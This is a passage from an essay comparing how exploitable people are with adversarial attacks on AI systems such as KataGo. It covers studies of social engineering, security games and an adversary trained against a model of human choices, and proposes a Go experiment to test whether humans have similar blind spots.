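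Supports also fail under pressure. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of attacks that trick people into giving away information or access, concludes that stress and a heavy workload make people more vulnerable, while knowledge of the field and some kinds of experience make them less so. The evidence was qualitative, and researchers had usually studied each factor separately. This conclusion fits the thought experiment about the tired driver, who could tell a child from a dummy but didn't use that ability.

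In the simulated security game in *Security under Uncertainty*, people defended more effectively against attackers who followed random strategies than against adaptive ones. They seemed to gradually realize that a random attacker's strategy never changed, and they learned to exploit a fixed, cautious attacker. This partly supports the fourth premise as a description of people, since they do adapt, but their advantage shrinks when the attacker adapts too.

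I think the defender's reply is right about much of everyday life, but it limits what the human example can show about AI systems. If people are hard to exploit mainly because they have rulers, colleagues and time, a reasoning system without such supports may not be as hard to exploit, however well it reasons.

### What nobody has been able to compare

No existing experiment shows whether people are harder to exploit than KataGo, or by how much, because nobody has optimised an attack against a human mind as researchers did against a frozen network. The memory-wipe thought experiment was meant to picture such an attack on a professional player.

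Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a model of human players instead of real people, which limits their attack. The model learned from ordinary play, so its predictions are least reliable in the unusual situations an adversary steers people into. The adversary may then learn to exploit errors in the model that people don't share. It got the model to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. The researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, but imperfect predictions could also explain the gap. Training directly on people might have produced a stronger attack.

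The experiments also measured different things, so a 70% share of choices in a game with squares and smiling faces isn't comparable with a 97% win rate against a superhuman Go program. Participants in the choice tasks had no expertise in them. The chess players were experts, but they faced problems that researchers had composed by hand. None of these experiments tested a trained adversary against experts in their own field who had normal thinking time and a reason to care about the result.

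Researchers could use Go to test whether people have blind spots like those found in AI systems. They could fit a model to one professional's recorded games, train an adversary against it, and have the professional play that adversary several times at normal speed. The model would be least accurate in unusual positions, which the adversary would seek out, so a loss by the adversary would be only weak evidence that the professional had no blind spot. If an otherwise weak adversary beat the professional repeatedly, and kept winning after the professional had studied the games, that would show that people can have a blind spot much like KataGo's.
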